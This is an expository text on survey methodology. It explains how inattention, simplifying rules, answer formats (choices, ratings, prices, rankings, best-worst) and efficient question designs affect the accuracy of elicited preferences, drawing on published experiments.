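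Random mistakes can bias estimates of a person's risk preferences because they don't always cancel out. Belzil and Jagelka illustrate this with a list of ten choices on which a person truly prefers the riskier lottery nine times. If her attention lapses and she chooses at random on 40 per cent of them, she gets a fifth wrong on average. That means 1.8 mistaken safe choices but only 0.2 mistaken risky ones. She ends up with an average of 7.4 risky choices and looks more cautious than she is. A person who truly prefers the safer lottery nine times would look bolder than he is by the same amount. The errors cancel on average for someone whose true choices split evenly, but no single list can produce an even split for everyone. Repeating the list doesn't help, because the bias is the same each time.

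Among the students, the estimated bias was largest for those who made little effort and whose risk aversion should have led them to choose mostly risky lotteries. The size of the bias can't be fully checked, because nobody knows the students' true risk aversion and the corrected figure depends on the model. Still, the correction lowers the complex design's estimate from 0.91 to 0.60, much closer to the 0.68 from the simple design, where effort hardly mattered. The researchers had also held back five further questions, in which students chose among six lotteries. The students' estimated risk aversion explained roughly twice as much of the variation in those choices after the correction.

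Complexity affected students' effort much more than fatigue did. Moving from the complex design to the simple one raised the median student's chance of making enough effort by 30 per cent, whereas a one-standard-deviation increase in fatigue lowered it by 2 per cent. A longer questionnaire might tire people more. Nearly all the inconsistency came from a lack of effort, and once the model accounted for this, the median student's risk aversion was almost perfectly stable.

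### Simplifying rules

Besides guessing, people can save effort by simplifying how they compare options. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes three standard theories of how people choose between two options. In Take The Best, people check one attribute at a time, starting with the one they consider most reliable, and decide as soon as the options differ. In tallying, they count the attributes on which each option is better. In the weighted sum, which most preference surveys assume, a large advantage on one attribute can make up for disadvantages on others.

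In the kidney pair from the beginning, tallying favours patient A, who is ahead on two attributes, while patient B is ahead on one. Take The Best favours A if the respondent looks at dependents first and B if she looks at work hours first. If she starts with life years, the patients tie, so she has to move on to another attribute.

Simplifying rules can make answers more consistent while moving them further from the target preference. Suppose that, on reflection, a respondent values one dependent as much as two years of waiting, but she saves effort by looking only at dependents. She must choose between a patient with one more dependent and a patient who has waited four years longer. On reflection she would prefer the second, but she picks the first every time. A researcher who repeats the question would take her for a careful respondent with strong views. A logit model fitted to her answers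 would give dependents a very large weight and waiting time none, whereas lapses would have left both weights positive.

Arrieta and Nielsen found evidence that harder questions lead people to use rules. In *Procedural Decision-Making In The Face Of Complexity* (2024), they gave people choices between lotteries with two, three or ten possible outcomes. Partway through, each person had to describe how they had been choosing so that someone else could reproduce their choices. Reading the description made the other person's guesses about those choices more accurate, by 2 percentage points for two-outcome lotteries and 12 points for ten-outcome ones. The share of people who said they had used a shortcut rose from 18 to 37 per cent.

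People whose choices someone else could reproduce perfectly were less likely to contradict themselves when a question was repeated (26 per cent did so at least once, compared with 43 per cent of the others). They were also less likely to choose a plainly worse lottery, so following a rule does not always lead to bad choices. But people picked their own methods, and those who follow clear rules may simply be more careful. Arrieta and Nielsen do not claim that following rules made people more consistent, or that consistency improved their choices.

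The comparison across the three groups suggests that consistency can be a poor guide to the quality of answers. With two-outcome lotteries, 43 per cent of people contradicted themselves at least once, and 19 per cent chose a plainly worse lottery at least once. With ten-outcome lotteries, the figures were 39 and 48 per cent. The share of people who made a clear mistake more than doubled, but a researcher who only repeated questions would have missed the increase.

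People can also carry a rule from one task to another. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025) looked at people who tended to choose near the middle when dividing a budget between two options. Of those who did so in a task about risk, 45 per cent also did so in a task about sharing with others, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. The researchers think the similar layout of the two tasks brought out this habit. Two measurements can therefore agree because people handled both tasks in the same way, even if their preferences about risk and sharing have little in common.

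A person who always chooses by one attribute may care about it more than anything else. In *Patient preferences for maintenance therapy in Crohn's disease*, 15 patients (9.6 per cent) chose this way. Seven always picked the option that was best for avoiding prednisone, a steroid, and five always minimised a rare risk of cancer. No patient failed either of the two checks in which one option was plainly worse. A patient who has had a bad time on steroids might well accept almost anything to avoid them, and her answers would look just like those of someone rushing to finish. Some sets of questions also make it more tempting than others to answer by a single attribute.

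Statistical models also can't easily separate respondents who ignored an attribute from those who care little about it. One common approach sorts respondents into a group that gives the attribute some fixed weight and a group that gives it none, then assumes the second group ignored it. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2012) argue that this confuses ignoring an attribute with ordinary differences in taste. If the fixed weight is large, someone who cares a little about waiting time fits the zero group better, even if she read every figure.

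Inattention and simplification often go together. Sandorf (2018), in *Did You Miss Something*, identified inattentive respondents as those who did not watch a survey's information videos to the end. Their choices were noisier, and they were more sensitive to cost and more likely to ignore everything else. Economists estimate what people would pay for a feature by dividing its weight by the weight on cost, so people who look mainly at the price will seem to value the features less than they do. A model that allows only for random lapses would not account for this undervaluation.

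### Screening and guidance

Many researchers remove suspect respondents before the analysis. *The Garbage Class Mixed Logit Model* instead adds a class to the statistical model for respondents who give low-quality answers. In four existing experiments, this had the same effect as screening by hand. Screening sometimes makes little difference. In *Does fare communication format matter* (2026), an experiment on public transport fares, 11.3 per cent of respondents always chose the same option, but leaving them out barely changed the main results.

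Consistency checks are better at finding people who guess than people who follow a rule. They may also remove people who read everything but were nearly indifferent, which makes the remaining sample look more decided than the population.

Researchers can instead try to prevent errors with tutorials and practice questions. But *Guidance or Misdirection* reviews evidence that such help can change the measured preferences as well as the amount of noise. For example, practice choices can fix respondents' attention on the first prices or other levels they see, and so change how much they appear willing to pay.

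## Choosing, rating, pricing and ranking

A researcher can use attention checks and tutorials, which leave the question unchanged, or can change the answer format by asking people to rate, price or rank options instead of choosing between two. The format limits how much the researcher can learn from one answer and affects how accurately people answer.

| Format | What the researcher learns from one answer | What the respondent has to do | Likely error |
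|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of two options is better, but not by how much | Look at two options and pick one | Few answers leave strengths uncertain; people may decide on one attribute |
| Numeric rating | Where one option lies on the respondent's own scale | Judge one option and keep using the scale in the same way | People use the scale differently, or give all the good options top marks |
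| "How many times better" | The ratio between two values | Put a number on a strength of preference | Large errors, which multiply along a chain of comparisons |
| Stated price | The option's value in money | Convert worth into money and understand the payment rule | Consistent under- or overstatement |
| Full ranking | The order of all the options | Keep many options in mind | Careless ordering, especially in a long list |
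| Best-worst choice | The top and bottom of a small set | Search the set twice | People may reject options on different grounds from those on which they choose |

None of these formats is best for every purpose. A more detailed answer is more useful only if people can give it accurately and the detail concerns what the researcher wants to know.

### Choices and numbers

Suppose a respondent in the kidney survey feels that patient A has a stronger claim than patient B, but her sense of how much stronger varies randomly from one occasion to the next. She could report the difference as a number, or she could just choose A, which wouldn't record the size of the difference. The table shows how many choices it would take to estimate the difference as precisely as one number does, assuming that the random variation follows a bell curve, has a known size and is the same in both formats.

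| True gap, in standard deviations of the noise | Chance of choosing the better option | Choices worth as much as one number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 98% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 69 |

For close decisions, two quick choices are worth more than one number. For lopsided ones the number is far more informative.

Detailed answers can still leave out what the researcher needs. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, asked people in Israel how they would ideally divide a public budget, then had them choose between pairs of other budgets. Suppose someone's ideal gives three departments 50, 30 and 20 per cent. We still don't know which of these she would like best:

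- 41, 30 and 29 per cent
- 43, 40 and 17 per cent
- 43, 26 and 31 per cent

If she adds up the departures from her ideal, she should pick the first budget. If she uses straight-line distance, which gives large departures more weight, she should pick the second. If she judges each budget by the department that falls furthest short of its ideal share, she should pick the third. Amster and colleagues tested five such models, and none consistently predicted most participants' choices. People often treated increases and cuts differently, which the researchers could not have learned from the ideal budgets alone.

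The researchers used pairwise choices to keep the questions easy, but only 1,778 of the 3,408 sets of answers they collected passed the attention checks.

### Scores and comparisons in crowd work

A researcher can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher, but can't turn a comparison back into scores. Scores would therefore always be at least as informative as comparisons if people compared options by first scoring each one in their heads, because the noise would be the same either way.

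Shah and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk with seven tasks. They recruited 100 workers for each task and randomly assigned them either to compare items or to give each item a number. They then turned the numbers into comparisons by comparing each worker's consecutive answers, and counted a tie as half an error.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
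|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

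Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in six of the seven tasks, although the difference was often small. It was also faster in all seven, with scoring taking between 1.4 and 2.3 times as long.

The tagline and search-result tasks come closest to measuring preferences, but their evidence is the weakest. They have no correct answers, so the researchers counted how often workers disagreed. Some of that disagreement may have reflected real differences in taste. Comparing also did slightly worse on the taglines.

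More errors per answer don't necessarily make the final estimate worse, because scores also carry information about size. Shah and colleagues therefore estimated the items' values in the three tasks where this was possible, using the answers of five randomly selected workers at a time. The table's first two columns give the average squared error per item. The last two compare the estimated order with the true one, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

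| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, scores | Match in order, comparisons | Match in order, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Distances | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Piano notes | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

For spelling mistakes, the two formats were about equally good at estimating the values, but comparisons were better at recovering the order. The result for distances is more surprising. Workers made nearly as few errors when scoring as when comparing, yet their pooled scores put the distances in almost random order, possibly because a wild guess can change an average a lot, whereas a mistaken comparison counts only once however wrong it is.

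### Why noise per answer decides

Would scores catch up if the researcher collected more of them? Shah and colleagues proved that they would not, in a model where the noise in both formats is random and follows a bell curve. If a researcher collects n ratings of d items, spread evenly, each item gets n/d ratings and the average squared error per item is

r² × d / n

where r is the standard deviation of the noise in one rating. For n comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the earlier result gives an average error per item of

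c × s² × d / n

where s is the noise scale and c depends on how spread out the items are. The number of items and the number of answers affect both errors in the same way, so they don't help to decide between the formats. Only the noise in each answer and the spread of the items matter.

In the earlier example of ten items with similar values and a noise scale of 1, 900 comparisons spread over all pairs gave a squared error of 0.18, summed over the ten scores. With 900 ratings the sum would be 0.1 × r², so ratings are more accurate than comparisons if r, measured on the same scale as the items' values, is below 1.34. Doubling the number of answers halves both errors, so the threshold stays the same. With a thousand items the threshold would be only slightly higher, at 1.41.

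The time each answer takes can change the result. If a rating takes twice as long as a comparison, the researcher gets only 450 ratings in the same time, and r has to be below 0.95. A researcher who pays by the hour should therefore compare noise per minute rather than per answer.

These noise levels depend on the people and the material, so a researcher has to measure them, for example in a pilot study that uses both formats. Even when the noise levels are known, the bounds that Shah and colleagues proved leave a middle range in which either format could be better. The model also leaves out bias, which is often a larger concern than noise for ratings.

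### When people use a scale differently

One reviewer may give nearly every conference paper between 6 and 10, while another never goes above 4. This difference does no harm if both review all the papers, because it shifts every paper's score equally, but if they review different papers, it can determine which ones are accepted.

Researchers can try to correct for this by estimating each reviewer's generosity, but reviewers' habits may be more complicated than raising or lowering every score by the same amount, and a few reviews are not enough to learn them. John Langford, programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, tried adjusting the scores and found it "significantly harmful". Many researchers have concluded that only the order of each reviewer's scores is worth keeping.

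Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that reducing scores to rankings loses information even when nobody knows how the reviewers use the scale. They assumed only that each reviewer gives a better paper a higher score. In their simplest case, two reviewers each receive one of two papers at random. Neither reviewer sees both papers, so a method based on rankings has no data and can only guess which is better.

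Suppose the generous reviewer would give the better paper 9 and the worse one 7, while the strict reviewer would give them 4 and 1.

| Who reviews the better paper | Better paper's score | Worse paper's score | Gap | Is the higher score right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous reviewer | 9 | 1 | 8 | Yes |
| Strict reviewer | 4 | 7 | 3 | No |

Always picking the higher score would be right half the time, no better than a coin toss. But the gap is larger when the higher score is right. This happens whenever the two assignments give opposite results, because the generous reviewer's leniency and the difference in quality add up in one assignment and work against each other in the other. Wang and Shah therefore pick the paper with the higher score with probability

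(1 + w) / 2

where w grows with the gap, for instance w = gap / (1 + gap). In the example, this rule picks the better paper 94 per cent of the time when the generous reviewer has it and 12.5 per cent of the time when the strict reviewer has it. On average it is right 53 per cent of the time.

The rule beats guessing whatever the papers' values and the reviewers' habits are, and Wang and Shah show that no rule without a random element can guarantee this. However, the guaranteed improvement may be tiny, as it is here. A researcher who knew more about the reviewers could choose a better function for w, but would then rely on the kind of assumption the method was meant to avoid.

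This result need not contradict the crowd-work experiments, because the two concern different situations. Wang and Shah assume that a person's scores agree with the ranking that person would give, and they limit their argument to careful evaluation, such as peer review. They acknowledge that in quick online tasks people often find ranking easier and may give scores that don't match their rankings. In the crowd-work experiments, scoring often produced more errors than comparing.

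### Stated prices

Prices avoid the problem of private scales, since a pound is the same amount for everyone, but they invite the underbidding described earlier.

*Noise and Bias in Eliciting Preferences* (Hey, Morone and Schmidt, 2007) compares choices with three kinds of price. At the University of York, 24 people attended five sessions on different days and judged the same 56 lotteries, arranged in 28 pairs, with prizes of up to £40. They chose between the lotteries in each pair on three occasions. They also stated the most they would pay for each lottery, the least they would sell it for, and its certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount they would find as good as the lottery. Participants then each played out one randomly selected question for real money, earning £34 on average.

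Under the payment rules, participants did best by stating their true values. The highest bidder for a lottery won it but paid only the second-highest bid. Bidding less than the lottery was worth to her therefore could not lower the price she paid, but it could lose her a lottery she would have been glad to buy. A similar rule applied to selling. For the certainty equivalent, the researchers drew a random amount, and the participant received it if it was at least as high as her stated figure. Otherwise she played the lottery.

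For each person, the researchers fitted a single measure of risk preference to all the answers and a separate noise level for each format. They also estimated how far each kind of price consistently differed from the lottery's true value to that person. In the table, a positive bias means the stated price was too low. The medians come from the researchers' published individual estimates.

| Format | Average noise | Median noise | Bias at a stated price of £0 | Bias at a stated price of £40 |
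|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | £3.59 | £1.70 | assumed to be zero | assumed to be zero |
| Certainty equivalent | £3.78 | £3.36 | −£0.32 | −£1.37 |
| Selling price | £4.04 | £3.74 | £3.03 | −£1.20 |
| Buying price | £4.41 | £4.88 | £7.97 | £3.74 |

Buying prices were both the noisiest and the most biased. Choices were the least noisy. For a typical participant, they were about half as noisy as certainty equivalents, but the averages show a smaller advantage because a few people chose very erratically. The researchers excluded one of these people from the average because that person's estimated noise was about £96,000. They also excluded two participants who had answered every question exactly as someone indifferent to risk would. With so few people, only the difference in noise between choices and buying prices was significant at the 5 per cent level.

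These noise levels considerably affect how often a researcher learns the right preference. According to the study's estimates, if one lottery were worth £3 more than another to the median participant, they would choose the better lottery 96 per cent of the time. A researcher who instead asked for a price for each lottery and compared the two would identify the better one 72 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of price. When the lotteries differ by only £1, the figures are 72 per cent for choices and about 60 per cent for prices.

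Someone who bids £8 too little for each of two lotteries will still put them in the right order, so underbidding hardly matters for ranking. It is a serious problem when the target is the price itself, as it is for a company deciding what to charge.

In an earlier version of the study, Hey and colleagues write in their conclusion that buying prices have the lowest noise, but their table shows that buying prices have the highest. They corrected the sentence in the November 2007 version. In the published article, also called *Noise and bias in eliciting preferences*, Hey, Morone and Schmidt (2009) state that noise is generally lowest for pairwise choice.

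The study's assumption that choices are unbiased is a harder problem. Hey and colleagues report that they tested for bias in choices and found none significant for any participant, but they did not publish the figures. They then set the bias to zero. Because choices helped determine each person's estimated risk preference, any bias in them could appear in the results as a bias in the prices.

We can work out how much this assumption matters from the mean squared error of a single answer. At a stated price of £0, it is 12.9 for choices, 14.4 for certainty equivalents, 25.5 for selling prices and 82.9 for buying prices. A bias of £1.24 would make choices as inaccurate as certainty equivalents, but it would take a bias of more than £8 to make them as inaccurate as buying prices. The case against buying prices is therefore strong, while the case for choices over certainty equivalents depends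 partly on the assumption. There is some reason to doubt the assumption, since the Canadian students in the previous section were making choices, and lapses made them look more averse to risk than they were.

People may even choose a safer lottery over a riskier one but then name a higher price for the riskier one, a pattern psychologists have known since the 1970s. Hey and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them that attributes many of these reversals to errors in pricing. In their published article, they conclude more cautiously that researchers should use a measured preference only in the setting where it was measured.

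### Task difficulty and numeracy

The best format may also differ from person to person. In another experiment, Canadian participants completed a simple and a complex task about risk. In the simple task, they chose one of six gambles, each with an even chance of a high or a low prize. The complex task was a list of ten choices between two lotteries, with probabilities that changed from row to row.

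A single choice among six gambles gives only a rough measure of risk aversion. Someone who picks the third gamble, for example, has a risk aversion between 0.71 and 1.16. The list can give a narrower range, but people have to work with changing probabilities, and some who don't understand the task alternate between the two columns.

The complex task predicted people's decisions better overall, although their answers were noisier. For people with strong numerical skills, the gain in accuracy outweighed the extra noise, but for people with weak skills, the simple task predicted about as well and produced less noise. Everyone did the simple task first, so the order may have contributed to the noise in the complex one, though the researchers thought this unlikely.

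Differences in skill can also be mistaken for differences in preference. *Robust inference in risk elicitation tasks* (2020) used a model in which some people can answer more noisily than others. In the experiment, cognitive ability predicted how noisily people answered rather than how much risk they liked. A researcher who gave everyone a complex task and ignored noise could wrongly conclude that people who are bad with numbers have unusual attitudes to risk.

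### How many times better

Some things differ too much in value to rate on a ten-point scale. If one research paper is a thousand times as valuable as another, a respondent can't express this with a 10 and a 1. In a ratio comparison, the respondent says which of two items is better and how many times better it is.

Nuño Sempere had six researchers use this format to value 15 pieces of research. All six were connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Their estimates differed widely. The same researcher could also give quite different answers when similar comparisons were presented in a different form, so the disagreement did not come only from different values.

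Inconsistency is easier to see in ratios than in choices. Suppose a researcher says A is 10 times as valuable as B, B is 5 times as valuable as C, and A is 20 times as valuable as C. The first two answers imply that A is worth 50 times as much as C, not 20. If she had only chosen the better item in each pair, her answers would have looked consistent.

The usual way to reconcile such answers is to take logarithms, which turn ratios into differences, and then find the values that fit best. Here, A comes out at about 7.4 times B and B at about 3.7 times C, which makes A 27 times as valuable as C. Averaging the raw ratios instead would turn random error into bias. If the true ratio is 10 and a person is equally likely to say 5 or 20, the errors cancel on the logarithmic scale, but the raw answers average 12.5.

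Errors build up along a chain of comparisons, as they do with ordinary choices. Linking 15 items takes at least 14 comparisons. If each answer is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the estimated ratio between the first and last items in a chain of 14 comparisons will typically be wrong by a factor of 13. The format also fails if an item has no value or does harm, because no positive ratio can then describe how much better another item is.

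### Rankings and best-worst choices

A respondent who ranks five items settles all ten pairs among them at once, but the ranking gives less information than ten separate choices would because the ten results are not independent. If she misjudges one item, she may put it in the wrong place relative to several others. The standard Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the respondent picks the best of the five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on.

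In best-worst choice, respondents pick only the best and the worst item from a small set. With four items, these two picks give the order of every pair except the middle two. The table shows how much information each kind of answer gives when the items are close in value, every item appears equally often, and the noise scale is the same in every format.

| Answer | Pairs settled | Worth in separate pairwise choices |
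|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 1 | 1 |
| Best of three | 2 | 1.3 |
| Best of five | 4 | 1.6 |
| Best and worst of four | 5 | 2.8 |
| Ranking of four | 6 | 3.8 |
| Ranking of five | 10 | 5.4 |

Under these conditions, one answer to a "pick the best" question never gives more information than two pairwise choices, however many options there are. Asking for the worst item as well is more productive than adding options, because the respondent has already looked at the whole set.

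In practice, the noise scale probably rises with the number of options. Shah and colleagues expect this and cite advice from psychology to compare no more than seven options at a time. The value of an answer falls with the square of the noise scale, so a noise scale 26 per cent larger would cancel the advantage of picking the best of five over a pairwise choice. A ranking of five would lose its advantage if the noise scale were 2.3 times as large, or if the ranking took as long as five or six pairwise choices. Shah and colleagues also found that, for small sets, the number of options changes the error only by a constant factor, so here too collecting more answers doesn't change which format is better.

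Best-worst choice adds a modelling risk. Researchers usually assume that people pick the worst item for the same reasons, in reverse, that they pick the best. But a patient might choose the best treatment by how well it works and reject the worst because of one frightening side effect. A model with one set of weights would then describe neither decision correctly.

Rankings can also show how a population is divided, an advantage unrelated to precision. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations that rank three proposals, A, B and C. In one, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the other, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is a tie in both populations, so a researcher who pools the pairwise choices can't tell a divided public from one with no pattern.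 A Bradley–Terry model would give the three proposals equal scores in both cases.

Asking people to choose the best of three would separate the two populations, because nobody in the divided one puts B first, compared with a third of people in the other. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that computing some common measures of disagreement, including how much a proposal's rank varies between people, requires at least this much information. Pairwise choices are enough if everyone's rankings come from a single Plackett–Luce model, but that assumption rules out this kind of split.

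A researcher could also find the split by asking each person about all three pairs and keeping each person's answers together. That takes three questions per person instead of one, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of proposals. Ouaguenouni and colleagues study this trade-off between each participant's effort and the number of participants a survey needs.

### Combining ratings and comparisons

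Researchers can combine formats. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) developed a model that learns one set of scores from both ratings and comparisons. It treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item of neutral value. The model estimates that neutral value along with the other scores, which puts both kinds of answer on one scale.

Fageot and colleagues tested the model in simulations with 100 items. When the aim was to estimate all the scores and both kinds of answer cost the same, it made little difference whether they used ratings, comparisons or an equal mixture, though comparisons alone did slightly better.

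Mixing ratings and comparisons helped when accuracy mattered most for the best items, as it does for a service that recommends videos. In these simulations, a few items were far better than the rest, and a comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating. The researchers used ratings first to find promising items, then concentrated the comparisons on those. In the most favourable case, the correlation between estimated and true scores, weighted towards the best items, was about 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9 with a mixture. Any split that gave each format at least a tenth of the budget worked about equally well.

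That case had a budget of 100,000 ratings or their equivalent. An even split would mean about 500 ratings of each item, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody could collect many independent ratings of the same item from one person. The simulated respondents also answered as the model assumes, without getting tired or changing how they used the scale. The simulations therefore show how mixing formats can reduce estimation error, but not how it affects elicitation error. Switching between formats might keep people alert or confuse them.

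The effort assumed for each task also differs from what happened on Mechanical Turk, where workers compared items faster than they scored them. The kind of item probably explains much of the difference. People can see at a glance which of two circles is larger, but they need longer to estimate the area of each. With long videos, watching takes most of the effort. Someone who has just watched one can give it a thumbs-up in a second, but to compare it with a video she hasn't seen, she has to watch that one too.

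*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) also recommends starting with ratings when the aim is to pick a few winners from a large pool, such as job applicants. Early comparisons are often wasted on two applicants who are both far from the top, and knowing which of them is better doesn't help to fill the job. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are enough to sort the pool roughly. But the strongest applicants all get a thumbs-up, so the researcher should then switch to comparisons to separate them.

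Goldberger and Rudi warn that a researcher who switches between ratings and comparisons by always asking the question that most reduces total uncertainty will ask for too many ratings. A researcher can learn from ratings, but not from comparisons, how good the applicants are on average. Learning that the whole pool is better than expected reduces the uncertainty about every applicant's quality, but it doesn't help to tell them apart.

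## Choosing informative questions, in advance or adaptively

After choosing a format such as pairwise comparison, a researcher still has to decide which pairs to show. Some pairs are many times as informative as others, but the more informative pairs are often the hardest for people to judge.

### Why informative questions are hard

A question with an obvious answer is nearly useless for measuring trade-offs. *Experimental design issues in choice-based conjoint applied to patient choice in healthcare* gives the example of a cancer drug with four possible side effects, each at a high or low level. If one version of the drug has low levels of all four, every patient will choose it, and the researcher won't learn which side effect matters most. She has to offer versions that are each better in some ways and worse in others, for example by giving every version exactly two side effects at the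 high level.

The size of the differences also matters. Suppose a respondent in the kidney survey values one dependent as much as two years of waiting, each dependent adds one unit of value, and the noise scale is one. The last column of the table shows how much the answer to each question reveals about her weight on dependents, relative to the middle question, which is set to 1.

| Patient A compared with patient B | Chance of choosing A | Information |
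|---|---|---|
| 3 more dependents, 6 more years waiting | 99.8% | 0.1 |
| 1 more dependent, 2 fewer years waiting | 50% | 1 |
| 3 more dependents, 6 fewer years waiting | 50% | 9 |

She is indifferent in both of the last two rows. But if her weight on dependents were slightly higher than the researcher thinks, the log-odds would change three times as much in the last row as in the middle one, and information grows with the square of that change. In the ideal question, therefore, each option has large advantages over the other, and these nearly cancel out.

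It is also an unpleasant question to answer, because the respondent has to weigh three people who rely on one patient against the six extra years that the other has waited. If the patients also differ in life years and work hours, her answer gives the researcher information about four weights at once, but she has to weigh four differences. The figures in the table hold only if she is equally consistent on every question. If her noise scale were three times as large on the last question as on the middle one, the last question would be no more informative.

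### Efficient designs

Most researchers choose all their questions in advance, usually with software that searches for a statistically efficient set. The most common criterion is D-efficiency. When a researcher estimates two weights, the pairs of values that fit the answers reasonably well form an ellipse, and with more weights the ellipse becomes a higher-dimensional region. A D-efficient design makes this region as small as possible for a given number of answers. The software measures the region's size by the determinant of the estimates' variance-covariance matrix, a table of how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in different weights move together.

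D-efficiency reduces the whole table to one number, which may not be the number the researcher needs. In the earlier example about pain and restrictions on daily activities, the correlation created by leaving out two combinations raised the variance of each weight by a third. The ellipse became longer but also thinner, so its area grew by only 15 per cent, while the variance of the difference between the weights doubled. A researcher who wants to know whether pain matters more than restrictions would therefore lose much more precision than the change in D-efficiency indicates. *Issues in the Design of Discrete Choice Experiments*, a summary of a 2018 symposium, lists other criteria for other purposes. C-efficiency, for instance, measures how precisely a design estimates a chosen combination of weights, such as the ratio that gives willingness to pay.

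To calculate any of these figures for a choice survey, the researcher has to assume weights before measuring them, because the information in an answer depends on how close the person is to indifference. She can assume that all the weights are zero, so that both options in every pair are equally likely to be chosen, or take values from earlier research. The symposium summary also describes a "soft launch", in which she gives the survey to a few respondents, estimates their weights and uses them to build a better design for the rest.

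The usual calculation also assumes that the noise scale doesn't depend on which questions people get. *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Louviere, Islam and colleagues, 2008) tested this with 44 experiments on two product categories, varying the number of attributes and how far their levels differed. People answered less consistently as the designs became more statistically efficient, regardless of the number of attributes.

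### How people respond to efficient designs

In a survey about end-of-life care, 525 people answered two sets of questions about care plans with seven attributes. The first set was 100 per cent efficient, with eight questions that used only the best and worst level of each attribute. The second was less efficient, included intermediate levels for most attributes, and gave each person four questions that required less trading off across all the attributes at once.

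On the first set, 60 per cent of people chose by a single attribute every time, most by picking the cheapest plan. A third of these, or 20 per cent of the whole sample, then traded off attributes at least once on the second set. The researchers concluded that efficient designs may lead some people to simplify. The weights they estimated from the efficient set were also smaller, which could mean either weaker preferences or less consistent choices.

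However, some people could have switched without ever simplifying. Suppose the full difference in price is worth 10 points to a respondent and the other six attributes together are worth 9. When every attribute differs by its full range, she will choose the cheapest plan all eight times, even if she reads and weighs everything. If the price difference shrinks to a third, it is worth 3.3 points and the other attributes can outweigh it, so she may choose a more expensive plan even though her preferences and her method of choosing are the same in both sets.

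Even then, the efficient design would have worked badly for her. The researcher could conclude from her eight choices of the cheapest plan that price matters more to her than the other six attributes combined, but couldn't tell how she ranks those six. The design would cause estimation error for this respondent, whereas the problem would be elicitation error for someone who had stopped reading after the price.

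A randomised trial among outpatients with schizophrenia in Germany found no such harm. Patients chose between descriptions of people whose outcomes and treatment differed on seven attributes. One group answered questions from a D-efficient design and the other from an orthogonal design, in which attribute levels vary independently. The estimated weights did not differ significantly between the groups, jointly or individually. The D-efficient design gave smaller standard errors for six of the seven weights, though the reduction was significant for only two. Its estimates predicted patients' choices slightly less well, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

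The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The end-of-life survey compared an extreme design with a much less demanding one, whereas the two designs in the German trial may have been similarly demanding. The trial could also have missed a modest difference, as its researchers acknowledge. They considered a design's effect on respondents a more pressing research problem than its statistical efficiency.

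Other comparisons of efficient and orthogonal designs have produced opposite results. Iles and Rose (2014), in *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country*, surveyed 623 people in four villages in northern India about their choice of healthcare provider. Respondents ignored more attributes with the efficient design, and the difference was larger among people who couldn't read. In a New Zealand survey about threatened species, respondents were most likely to consider every attribute when the design was efficient. Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, suggest that the difficulty of the survey and people's familiarity with its subject may explain the disagreement. The researchers also suspect that how a design was constructed mattered less than whether some attributes were the same for both options.

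### Making some attributes the same

Researchers call this level overlap. In the kidney pair, both patients gain 25 life years, so the respondent can skip that line, but the researcher learns nothing about the weight of life years.

Jiang and colleagues tested overlap using health states described by five attributes, such as mobility and pain. They randomly assigned 1,432 Australians to eight designs. Four construction methods each produced one design without overlap and one in which two of the five attributes were the same in every pair. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many people had considered all the attributes and how many had considered none.

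| Construction method | Considered all five: no overlap | Considered all five: overlap | Considered none: no overlap | Considered none: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator-developed | 28% | 31% | 15% | 22% |
| Ngene software | 25% | 54% | 9% | 23% |
| SAS software | 22% | 49% | 12% | 18% |
| Bayesian D-efficient | 23% | 28% | 18% | 14% |

Overlap greatly increased full attention with two of the methods and slightly increased it with the others. Surprisingly, in three of the four cases it also increased the estimated share of people who considered nothing. These figures probably overstate how much people ignored, since models of this kind can classify people as ignoring an attribute when they only care little about it. But people classed as considering nothing spent a median of 3.2 minutes on the 21 questions, compared with 6.3 minutes for those classed as considering everything.

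If overlap makes two of five attributes the same in each pair, each attribute differs in only three-fifths of the pairs, so an answer gives about 60 per cent as much information about each attribute's weight. Because information depends on the square of consistency, people would have to answer 29 per cent more consistently to make up for the loss. In a randomised experiment with 3,320 respondents, Jonker and colleagues found that overlap raised consistency by 30 per cent, which would be just enough to offset the loss in this example. Overlap with colour coding raised consistency by more than 60 per cent, which would give about 50 per cent more information than a design without overlap.

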